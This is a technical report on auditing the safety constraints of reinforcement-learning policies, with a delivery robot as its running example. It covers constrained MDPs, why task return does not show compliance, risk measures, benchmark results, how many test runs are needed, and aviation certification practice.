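# Auditing learned safety constraints: how to check that a neural policy obeys its constraints, and what checking after training cannot show

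## What a learned policy is and what an audit of its constraints must establish

Auditing a learned safety constraint means checking, independently of the developer, that a controller produced by machine learning stays within the limits on its behaviour. Most such controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself to collect a larger total. Engineers want to use this method in safety-critical work such as driving and running energy systems. But the number measures success at a task, and it may leave out harm or give it the wrong weight. A controller can therefore do its job well and still break rules that the people around it take for granted.

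This report uses a delivery robot as its running example. The robot drives along pavements to a customer's door and must not hit anyone. Its environment is everything its software does not decide, including the streets, the weather, the pedestrians and the grip of its own wheels. At each moment the environment is in some state. The robot receives a partial observation of that state from its cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and picks an action, such as driving forward or braking. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, in this case a neural network. The reward is the number that training increases, for example ten points for reaching the door minus a little for every second of delay. The return is the total reward over a trip.

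Designers write rules in terms of features, such as the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed or the colour of the pedestrian signal, because nobody can write a sensible rule about people from raw camera pixels. Some features come almost directly from a sensor, while others come from an encoder, a learned function that compresses an observation into a short list of numbers called the latent.

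A policy and its environment act on each other in a closed loop. If the robot drifts towards the kerb, its next image shows the kerb from an angle that was perhaps rare in training, and its next action depends on that image. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) treats this loop as the main difference between checking a policy and checking an image classifier. The policy helps determine which states it will meet, and even a policy that is robust at every step can violate a safety rule once small errors have compounded over a long run.

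Robots like this one already share streets with the public. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* describes an accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. The robot drove onto the crossing against a red light, and a bus braked sharply but hit it, causing standing passengers to fall. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured. In Arizona, a woman has sued the same operator, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in a parking garage in 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

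### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to keep harm apart from task success is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P$ that give the chance of each next state after each action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds cost functions $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, each of which assigns a number to every state and action, and a budget $\xi_j$ for each cost. In the notation of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

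$$\max_{\pi}\; G_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

For the robot, $c_1$ could be 1 in any time step when it touches a person and 0 otherwise, and $c_2$ could be 1 whenever it enters a crossing on red. The framework predates deep learning by decades. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) maximised one discounted reward under several inequality constraints. Altman's book on the subject, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), gave delays, losses and throughput as the typical quantities to trade off. New work on safe reinforcement learning, such as *SGPC* (2026), still starts from the same model.

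The discount and the expectation in the formula both matter to an auditor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision in the first step adds 1 to the cost and a collision a hundred steps later adds about 0.37, so a low $J_1$ may partly reflect harm that comes late in the trip. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the cost a separate discount factor, which lets a designer weigh distant harm differently from distant reward. Because the formula uses an expectation, the budget limits the average cost over trips. Stricter definitions of constraint satisfaction limit the cost of every trip or forbid certain states outright.

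Subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward can fail to single out the best policy that satisfies a constraint, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot can cross a busy plaza, for a return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.4, or take a quiet detour, for a return of 6 and no cost. The budget is 0.1. The best policy within the budget crosses the plaza on a random quarter of trips, for an average return of 7 and an average cost of 0.1. Now replace the constraint with a penalty of $\lambda$ points per unit of cost. If $\lambda$ is below 10, the best policy always crosses the plaza, and if it is above 10, the best policy always takes the detour. At $\lambda = 10$ every mixture of the two ties, including the one that crosses the plaza every time and exceeds the budget. The 1996 paper proved a more general result: with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most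 $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. Lindner and colleagues note that some constrained problems have only randomised optimal policies, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic one.

There is a second way to write the cost which makes the separation plainer. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to be in state $s$ and take action $a$. Then, for finite sets of states and actions,

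$$G_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad J_j(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c_j(s,a).$$

Both sums use the same weights, which are determined by the policy's behaviour, and the second sum does not include the reward. So anyone who can observe where the robot goes and what it does there can calculate its cost without knowing what its developer rewarded.

Lindner and colleagues assume that each cost is a weighted sum of features, $c_j(s,a) = \phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, where $\mathbf{f}$ returns $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and the vector $\phi_j$ holds the weights. A robot's cost might put a large weight on closeness to a person and a smaller one on speed. Adjusting $\phi_j$ changes how the constraint weighs these features, but making it depend on something they don't capture requires changing $\mathbf{f}$.

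### The four parts of an audit claim

An audit needs a claim with four parts: a constraint, a policy, an environment in which the claim holds, and the evidence for it. "The robot is safe" is too vague to check. A complete claim might be that version 7 of the robot's driving policy, with its emergency brake active, keeps the expected discounted contact cost at or below 0.1 per trip on dry pavements in one district between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The evidence would be a log of trips whose starting points an outside party drew at random.

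A statement of the constraint must include either its cost function and budget or the set of states the robot must never reach, along with the features used to define it. The policy means one exact set of network weights plus any other component that can change its actions, because an update to either produces a different controller. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the same point about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An accurate conclusion about them can become misleading within days or weeks, so the paper recommends that every finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse when those no longer hold. This practice also suits audits of a robot that receives new software every month.

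The environment is the easiest part to leave out. Engineers in older safety-critical fields include it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, for example, defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the dependence on the environment explicit by writing expected cost as $J_c(\pi, f)$, a function of the policy and of the dynamics $f$. It requires the budget to hold under the true dynamics $f^*$, which nobody knows. A simulator uses a different $f$, so ten thousand simulated trips without a violation are evidence about the real pavement only to the extent that the simulator matches it in the ways that matter, such as how suddenly children change direction.

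Evidence can be test runs, a proof about the network, or a proof about the closed loop over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a demanding version in which a verifier issues a proof certificate that a system meets a safety specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, relative to a mathematical model of the world. This guarantee still depends on the model. If the model omits something, the certificate remains valid relative to the model, but the robot may still hit someone. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) sets out an audit protocol that also requires each record the argument relies on to declare its scope. Where an auditor has measured how well a detector works, the report must give both its detection rate and its false alarms, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection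 rate.

A policy is auditable, in the sense used here, if someone other than the developer can check such a claim without relying on the reward or the training record. This is narrower than the usual meaning. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, and distinguishes it from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it decides). An opaque policy can be auditable, provided an outsider can run it, observe the true state of its environment and compare its behaviour with a stated constraint.

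The definition leaves out the reward because training has already increased it and the cost sum above does not contain it. It also leaves out the training record, because that record mostly describes earlier versions of the network and was logged by the party with an interest in the result. The record can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes and model internals, and such access can show where to look for faults. But the evidence for the claim must be sufficient without the training record.

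The Tallinn accident shows some of what is missing when outsiders cannot check what a robot did. The transport company said that the robot left the scene, while Starship said its telemetry showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and waiting there for several minutes. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that a board member of the transport company said it was up to the police to establish what had happened. It ought to be easy to settle where a robot stood for a few minutes, but doing so depends on data that the operator holds.

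### During training, after training and at run time

Developers can address a policy's safety during training, after training, or during operation, and the auditor examines something different in each case.

During training, a developer can solve the constrained problem directly or block dangerous actions as the robot explores. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained with and without a shield that blocks actions above a set risk, in a small grid world where an agent could slip into lava. The risk thresholds were 0.01 and 0.001, and results were averaged over five runs. The shielded agents earned high reward early and committed few violations, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. A network trained with its dangerous options always removed has had little chance to learn to avoid them,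 so an audit's claim must state whether the policy will be deployed with the shield.

Post-hoc verification means testing or analysing a policy after training, when its weights are fixed. Most of what follows concerns this kind of verification. As Marzari and colleagues describe it, a verification program takes the trained policy and a safety property, then produces a counterexample, establishes a guarantee, or maps the regions of the state space where the policy fails. The weakness of post-hoc verification is that the network may not have been trained to be easy to check.

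At run time, a safety filter can check each proposed action and replace unsafe ones, sometimes using a certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties imply that the constraint holds. The filter itself may need an audit. *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method that falls back on a learned backup policy, has one mode that guarantees safety from the start of training but assumes full knowledge of the transition probabilities. Another mode needs no model of the environment and estimates the danger of each action from data, but it guarantees only that the estimate will eventually converge to the correct value. A delivery robot in a new city can rely only on the second guarantee, because no one can specify the transition probabilities of its surroundings.

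### Where learning enters

An audit claim involves a policy, a constraint function and features, any of which may be learned. Each learned part adds a new way for the claim to look true when it is false.

Even when people wrote the constraint and reliable instruments measure the distance to every pedestrian, the policy itself may fail in states that no test covered. For example, it may brake for people who are standing or walking but drive on towards someone kneeling to tie a shoelace. If nobody was kneeling in the test streets, the claim "this policy never touches a person" would have looked true. This is the most tractable of the failures because an auditor who encounters such a state will recognise the violation on sight.

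This is no longer true when the constraint also comes from data. Developers learn constraints because cost functions, like rewards, are difficult to specify by hand. Lindner and colleagues give the example of driving, where many people can demonstrate how to keep an appropriate distance from other cars but few could write it down as a formula. Suppose that the robot's developer infers a constraint from recordings of careful human operators who all worked on wide pavements. The inferred rule might be "keep to the middle of the pavement", which fits every recording. An audit would then correctly confirm that the robot keeps to the middle, even though on a narrow street that is where the people are.

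People make the same mistake when they write constraints by hand, and Tallinn is an example. The robot hit no pedestrian and the injured were inside the bus, so a cost function that counted only contact between the robot and a person would have recorded a cost of zero. But anyone can read a written constraint and object that it ignores bus passengers, which they can't do when the constraint is stored as the weights of a second network.

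A constraint that depends on learned features is also harder to check, because the features can be wrong. Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. If that explanation is correct, then whether or not a neural network read the light, the robot may have had the rule "do not enter on red" and may have obeyed it, because the feature it was given had the value "not red". In that case, an auditor who read only the robot's internal log would find no violation. If an encoder maps a red light beside a bright advertisement to the same latent as a green light, a policy, learned cost or safety filter that works only from the latent cannot tell the two apart. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, similarly warns that errors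 in observations or state can propagate into unsafe decisions and persist through later updates, so good predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

The occupancy weights $\mu_\pi$ make it possible to state what these errors cost. Let $c$ be the cost people care about, and let $\hat c$ be the one the system computes from its learned features. Because both are sums over the same weights,

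$$J_c(\pi) = J_{\hat c}(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\big[c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big].$$

An audit that uses only the learned cost measures only the first term on the right. The second term is the amount by which the learned cost understates the true cost, averaged over the places the policy visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the weights add up to 100 steps, so an average shortfall of 0.001 per step adds 0.1 to the true cost, which is the robot's entire budget in the plaza example. The shortfall also depends on the policy. Training for return under a limit on $\hat c$ allows the robot to spend its time wherever $\hat c$ is low, including places where it is low by mistake, and favors those places whenever the shortest route to the customer runs through them.

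## Why a high task score does not show that a constraint holds

The delivery robot's return does not measure the harm it causes, so an auditor has to measure that harm separately. The auditor first has to decide what counts as staying within the limit, because harm varies from trip to trip and a policy can be acceptable on average but terrible on its worst trips.

### Four readings of "the constraint is satisfied"

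Let $C$ be the undiscounted cost of one trip and $\xi$ the budget. $C$ is random because streets, weather and pedestrians differ between trips.

The first reading limits the expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]\le\xi$, as the constrained Markov decision process does. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) calls this the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning. The second reading, a chance constraint, limits the probability of a violation to at most $\delta$, so that $P(C>\xi)\le\delta$.

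The third limits the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of trips. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{u}\Big\{u+\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the minimising $u$ is the cost that separates the worst trips from the rest.

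The fourth reading requires $C\le\xi$ in every allowed case. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar requirement, that the limit holds with probability 1. A true worst-case claim instead covers every condition in a specified set, such as all pedestrian speeds up to three metres per second, however rare some of them are.

Now take a robot whose trips cost 0 in 99.5% of cases and 100 in the other 0.5%, with a budget of 1.

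| Reading | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | passes |
| Probability of exceeding the budget | 0.5% | passes if the tolerance is 1%, fails if it is 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 1% of trips | 50 | fails |
| Worst case | 100 | fails |

The worst 1% of trips consists of all the bad ones and an equal number of harmless ones, so it averages 50. The formula gives the same answer at $u=0$, where it is $0.5/0.01$. A CVaR claim is incomplete without its fraction, because the result depends heavily on it. The worst 5% of trips average 10, and the worst half average exactly 1, which would pass.

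A second robot might have a cost of 0.5 on every trip because it passes people a little too closely. It has the same mean cost as the first robot and passes all four tests. An auditor who sees only the mean cannot tell it from a robot that seriously hurts someone on one trip in 200. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows earlier work in calling a policy safe when its mean cost divided by the limit is at most 1. Both robots score 0.5 under that rule, so both count as safe.

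If the CVaR is within the budget, then so is the mean, and at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ of trips exceed the budget. A limit on the mean implies much less. By Markov's inequality, a mean cost of at most 1 still allows up to 1% of trips to have a cost of 100 or more.

The survey also proves that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. The proof adds up the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step, a sum that can overcount the probability of ever entering one but can't undercount it. A limit on the expected count therefore also limits the probability, but only if the count is undiscounted. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99, a robot could touch someone for one step, a hundred steps into every trip, and still meet a budget of 0.5.

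The survey shows that a limit on every trip is equivalent to a limit on each step, where no step may use more than what remains of the budget. An auditor reading a log can therefore identify the moment when a trip exceeded its limit, which isn't possible when the limit applies only to the average across trips.

A policy with a lower average cost can still collide more often. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a simulated wheeled robot learned to cross a ten-metre arena with eight obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to the cost, and a collision ended the run. RCPO, a method that limits expected cost, had the lowest average cost of the constrained methods, at 1.17, and collided in 4.0% of runs. The method He and colleagues proposed, which limits CVaR, had a higher average cost of 1.52 but collided in only 1.7%. The collision rates varied by 4.9 percentage points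 between training runs, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

Another method in the same experiment, SAC-Lagrangian, collided in 36% of runs, yet its average cost was 3.52, far below the threshold of 10 that the paper set for its own method. A crash ends the run and stops the cost from accumulating, so a robot that crashes early can have a low average cost. Training with a CVaR constraint does not guarantee few collisions either, as a rival CVaR method collided in 24% of runs.

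### What a penalty does to the evidence

Many developers train a policy on a single score that subtracts a penalty for harm. The plaza example showed that such a score can fail to identify the best policy that obeys the constraints. An even smaller example shows how it affects an audit.

The robot makes one decision. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. If the robot chooses A with probability $p$, its expected return and its expected cost both equal $p$, so the best lawful policy has $p=0.3$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, training instead maximises

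$$p-\lambda p=(1-\lambda)\,p .$$

As in the plaza, no value of $\lambda$ makes the best lawful policy the only optimum. The highest-scoring choice is always A when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always B when it is above 1, and every policy scores 0 when it is exactly 1. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that a fixed weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

Suppose an auditor receives only the penalised score. At $\lambda=1$, a score of 0 could come from a robot that never does harm or from one whose cost is more than three times the budget. At $\lambda=0.5$, the best lawful policy scores 0.15 and always choosing A scores 0.5, so a higher score means a larger violation. The developer could work out the cost by separating the two terms, but then the evidence would be the cost, not the score.

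The effect of a penalty also depends on the task reward, but the limit set by a budget does not. If the company doubles the reward for A, perhaps because customers now pay more for fast delivery, the score becomes $(2-\lambda)p$, and the old penalty of 1 now makes always choosing A the single best policy. The budget still requires expected cost to be at most 0.3, so it still forbids every $p$ above 0.3. An auditor who approved the penalty weight before the change would have to assess it again.

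For some constraints, no single function of states and actions can serve as the penalty in every task. Lindner and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. One cost counts the first action, another counts the second, and each has a budget of one half. The only policy that meets both budgets chooses each action with probability one half. If a penalty replaces the constraints, this policy is optimal only when both actions have the same reward after the penalty. In a task that already rewards them equally, the penalty must therefore be the same for both. But if a second task gives the second action one extra point, the optimal policy under that penalty always chooses the second action and exceeds its budget.

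### Return and cost in separate columns

Researchers who build benchmarks have largely accepted this argument. Reporting return and cost separately goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. At every step, the software returns a reward and a separate cost. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, recommended three measurements: the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. It also proposed ranking any policy that breaks the constraint below every policy that satisfies it, whatever their returns.

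They averaged their first results over 18 environments and scaled them so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs, had a return of 1 and a constraint violation of 1. TRPO, which also ignored the costs, had the highest return (1.09) and the largest violation (1.13). The two methods with adaptive penalties had returns of only 0.24 and 0.33, and violations below 0.03. Ranking the five methods they tested by return would have almost exactly reversed their order for safety.

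CRAX is a recent and much faster benchmark in the same tradition. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually with ten training runs each, and measured the final policies over 128 episodes. They called a policy safe if its average cost stayed below 25. In the task Point Push, a simple robot pushes a block to a goal and incurs a cost when it comes too close to hazards. The easiest level gave these results:

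| Method | Return | Rank by return | Cost | Rank by cost, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 64.5 | 1 | 227.7 | 7 |
| FOCOPS | 64.3 | 2 | 24.4 | 3 |
| P3O | 47.7 | 3 | 26.7 | 5 |
| PPOSauté | 41.7 | 4 | 244.3 | 8 |
| PPOCost (fixed penalty) | 26.9 | 5 | 150.8 | 6 |
| PPOLag (adaptive penalty) | 26.6 | 6 | 17.6 | 1 |
| CRPO | 17.3 | 7 | 25.0 | 4 |
| PPOPID (adaptive penalty) | 17.2 | 8 | 19.9 | 2 |

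PPO and FOCOPS have almost the same return, but PPO's cost is more than nine times as high. PPOCost and PPOLag also have nearly equal returns, but only PPOLag is within the budget. Results on this task varied between training runs, with confidence intervals of around 30% of the mean, so methods with neighbouring ranks could easily swap places, but that variation is too small to explain a ninefold difference in cost.

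Return can also rise with little change in cost when only a method's settings differ. In a smaller set of runs on Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues reduced the size of PPOLag's learning updates. Its return rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost barely moved, from 24.6 to 24.9.

Across all 24 combinations of task and level, PPOLag was safe most often, in 96%, but had the highest return of any safe method in only two. P3O was safe in 71% and had the highest return of any safe method in eight. The choice between them depends on whether compliance or performance matters more.

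PPOCost is a larger version of the two-action example, since it subtracts one point of reward per unit of cost in every task. In a task that limits a humanoid's running speed, the cost was 1.0, so nearly all the budget went unused, and PPOLag achieved a higher return within the same budget. On Point Push, the cost reached six times the budget with the same penalty weight. On Point Goal, where the robot must reach goals among hazards, the cost rose from 10.2 to 50.2 to 87.5 over the three levels.

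On some tasks, a policy with a high score also obeys the constraint. When a humanoid had to move forward under a fairly high ceiling, plain PPO had the best return and stayed within the cost budget, at 20.2, even though it was trained without the constraint. Under a lower ceiling its cost was 52.1, which is over the budget, and only the cost measurements distinguish the two cases.

A high return can sometimes prove that a policy broke its constraint. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems from operations research, reports reward and cost separately. Some of its problems are deterministic, so an optimisation program can calculate the highest return possible without breaking any constraint. A policy that exceeds this maximum must have broken a constraint, but a policy with a lower return may have broken one too.

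All these benchmarks measured safety only by expected cost, a limitation that Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. A method in the "safe" column could still behave like the robot with one disastrous trip in 200. How many test episodes it would take to notice is a separate statistical question.

### Could a good enough reward replace the constraint?

A natural objection is that these failures come from bad rewards. A competent designer would include the right penalty for harm, and maximising the reward would then make the policy safe. This objection draws on the reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

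In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed that a suitable reward exists if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. One of them, independence, requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that a budget can violate independence, and the two-action problem gives another. The designer prefers choosing A 30% of the time, which is lawful, to choosing it 40% of the time, which is not. If a coin flip decides between each of these policies and always choosing B, A is chosen 15% and 20% of the time. Both mixtures are lawful and the second has the higher return, so the designer's preference reverses, which violates independence.

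A city that licenses delivery robots is likely to set a fixed limit on harm, and the auditor's job is to find out whether the robot keeps to it. A defender of the hypothesis can object to budgets themselves, because someone with consistent preferences would accept more harm when the gain is large enough, rather than allow a cost of 0.30 and forbid 0.31 whatever the benefit. This is a reasonable view of how a society should choose its limits, which is a separate question from whether the robot obeys them.

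The objection is stronger on technical grounds, because some combinations of rewards and penalties do produce policies that obey their constraints. *ReLOAD* notes an exception to the fallacy when the threshold is close to its highest or lowest possible value. If the budget in the two-action problem is 0, any penalty above 1 produces the correct policy, which is to always choose B. A heavy penalty can therefore work for a rule such as "never enter on red", although the designer must still know how large the competing reward might become.

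Penalties that apply only above the budget can handle the intermediate cases. *CSPO* (2026) explains that some penalties with a sharp corner at the budget reproduce the constrained optimum at a finite weight, under certain conditions, while smooth ones typically need an infinite weight. In the two-action problem, a penalty of $\rho\max(0,\,p-0.3)$ gives exactly $p=0.3$ for every $\rho$ above 1. The smooth version, $\rho\max(0,\,p-0.3)^2$, gives $p=0.3+1/(2\rho)$ when $\rho$ is at least about 0.7, which is always over the budget. *CSPO* adds that in practice the weights often have to be large or chosen for each problem, which can make learning unstable and the policy overcautious.

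*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) goes further and obtains a chance constraint from a reward. The policy observes a running total of its cost, and the penalty, $\lambda$ times the trip's whole cost, applies only to trips that reach a limit $c_{\max}$. Let $\Psi^*$ be the best return with no rule at all and $\bar\Psi$ the best return of a policy that never reaches the limit. The careful policy pays no penalty, so the best penalised policy must score at least $\bar\Psi$. Its return cannot exceed $\Psi^*$, so its expected penalty is at most the difference. Each bad trip pays at least $\lambda c_{\max}$, and therefore

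$$P(C\ge c_{\max})\le\frac{\Psi^*-\bar\Psi}{\lambda\,c_{\max}} .$$

With the plaza's returns of 10 and 6, a limit of 1 and a tolerance of 0.5%, a penalty of 800 points per unit of cost is enough.

This proof shows that a reward can enforce a constraint. The designer still needs to define a separate cost, because the penalty has to include the cost, its limit and the tolerated probability. More importantly for an audit, the proof applies to the best policy for that reward, and a trained network may fall well short of it.

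In the CRAX results, PPOSauté was safe in only 25% of cases, even though it lets the policy observe its remaining budget and penalises it for going over. On Point Goal, penalties of 1 and 5 left its cost above 90. A penalty of 20 brought the cost down to 12.2, but the return fell to −11.2, so the robot had become safe by failing at its task. Other methods kept the cost close to 25 on the same task with returns above 30. Even when a reward is correct in theory, an auditor therefore still has to measure the trained policy's cost.

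Ray and colleagues consider the objection that people can get cost functions wrong too, so a separate constraint may only move the problem of specifying what we want. They accept that developers may need to learn costs from human data, as some already do with rewards. They still favor keeping costs and rewards separate, partly because they conjecture that learned costs would transfer between tasks better than learned rewards. A rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling the next.

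## What a finite number of test runs can establish

A robot that hurts someone on one trip in 200 would look harmless in most short tests. Tomilin and colleagues ran each of their final policies for 128 episodes, and this robot has a 53% chance of hurting no one in 128 independent trips. An auditor needs to know how many trips without harm it takes to rule out a given rate of harm.

Suppose that each trip violates the constraint with the same unknown probability $p$, whatever happened on the other trips. The chance that $n$ trips are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ grows, and it reaches 5% when

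$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true violation rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of a clean record. An auditor who sees a clean record can therefore put the rate below the bound with 95% confidence.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
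| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a particular robot is safe. If a company submits 1,000 policies that all violate the constraint slightly more than once per thousand trips, about 50 of these unsafe policies will pass a test of 3,000 trips.

The auditor also has to decide before testing how many trips to run and how many violations to allow. Ruling out a violation rate of one in a thousand takes 3,000 trips if the plan allows no violations, and about 4,700 if it allows one. The auditor can't instead keep testing until the robot completes 3,000 trips in a row without a violation, because a robot with any violation rate below 100% will eventually do that.

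### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

A company with 1,000 robots that each make 20 trips a day would need 150 days to complete 3 million trips. If it replaces the policy every month, each version makes only 600,000 trips, enough to rule out a rate of one in 200,000.

Aviation's targets are far stricter. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, puts the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at around one per billion flight hours. If the failure rate is constant, the same calculation requires 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft.

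Conventional flight software has not passed such a test either. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the usual practice in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024). Safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and do not quantify software reliability. Instead, developers follow a recognised process meant to keep errors rare, and engineers design the rest of the system to tolerate those that remain.

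That approach is harder to apply to a neural network, because engineers can't identify the weights that implement a requirement such as "stop at red". In a paper for a regulators' conference, EASA (2026) notes that it may be difficult to describe a data-driven system's behaviour fully by breaking its requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional systems.

Issue 02 deals with the gap mainly by keeping machine learning out of the most critical functions. EASA will initially accept only applications with no learned components at assurance levels A or B, the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It plans to revisit this limit as experience grows.

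For less critical functions, developers must test on data they kept out of training. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, they must use their measurements to estimate the probability of each type of failure conservatively, with a margin for the difference between errors on the training data and errors in operation. EASA concedes that these errors are averages, and that more research is needed to connect machine learning probabilities with safety analysis. Developers must also detect inputs outside the conditions they designed for, and keep checking their assumptions against data from operation.

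Engineers can reach small failure rates by combining components. If two components each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. But two networks trained on the same images may both fail when the sun is low, and then the second adds little protection. EASA therefore asks developers to check that duplicated components have uncorrelated errors.

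The rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and in June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. The consultation on Issue 03 closed in August. EASA states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

### Why the test runs must be separate

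The calculation above assumes that the developer chose one policy before the test, but developers usually train many and keep the best. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies that each violate the constraint slightly more than once per thousand trips, and tests each on the same 3,000 simulated trips. Each policy has a 5% chance of finishing with no violations, so on average five of them pass. The developer picks one that passed and truthfully reports 3,000 trips without a violation.

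An auditor can correct for this by adding up the chances that each bad policy passes, and requiring the total to be at most 5%:

$$100\,(1-p)^n\le 0.05 .$$

For a rate of one in a thousand, $n$ must be about 7,600. The sum is valid even though all the policies were tested on the same trips, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

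The number of trips needed grows slowly with the number of candidate policies, and a million candidates need only about 16,800 trips. But training searches through far more candidates than that. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, for which the same calculation gives about 22 billion trips.

Separating the choice of policy from the test takes much less work. The developer chooses a policy by any method, freezes its weights, and then runs 3,000 new trips that played no part in the choice. Because these trips test only one policy, the original calculation applies.

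If the policy fails, the developer will train another, which needs to be tested on new trips. Even with new trips, if ten bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The auditor can keep the total chance of passing a bad policy below 5% by allowing a 2.5% error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on. Each attempt then needs about 700 more clean trips than the one before.

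### Seldonian algorithms

Some training methods have a separate test built in. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Such an algorithm $a$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy or other model that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values over the limit. The only random element is the data. With $\delta=0.05$, an algorithm that ran on many independent data sets would return an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time.

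The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part for candidate selection, the search for a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test that follows. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for this one candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

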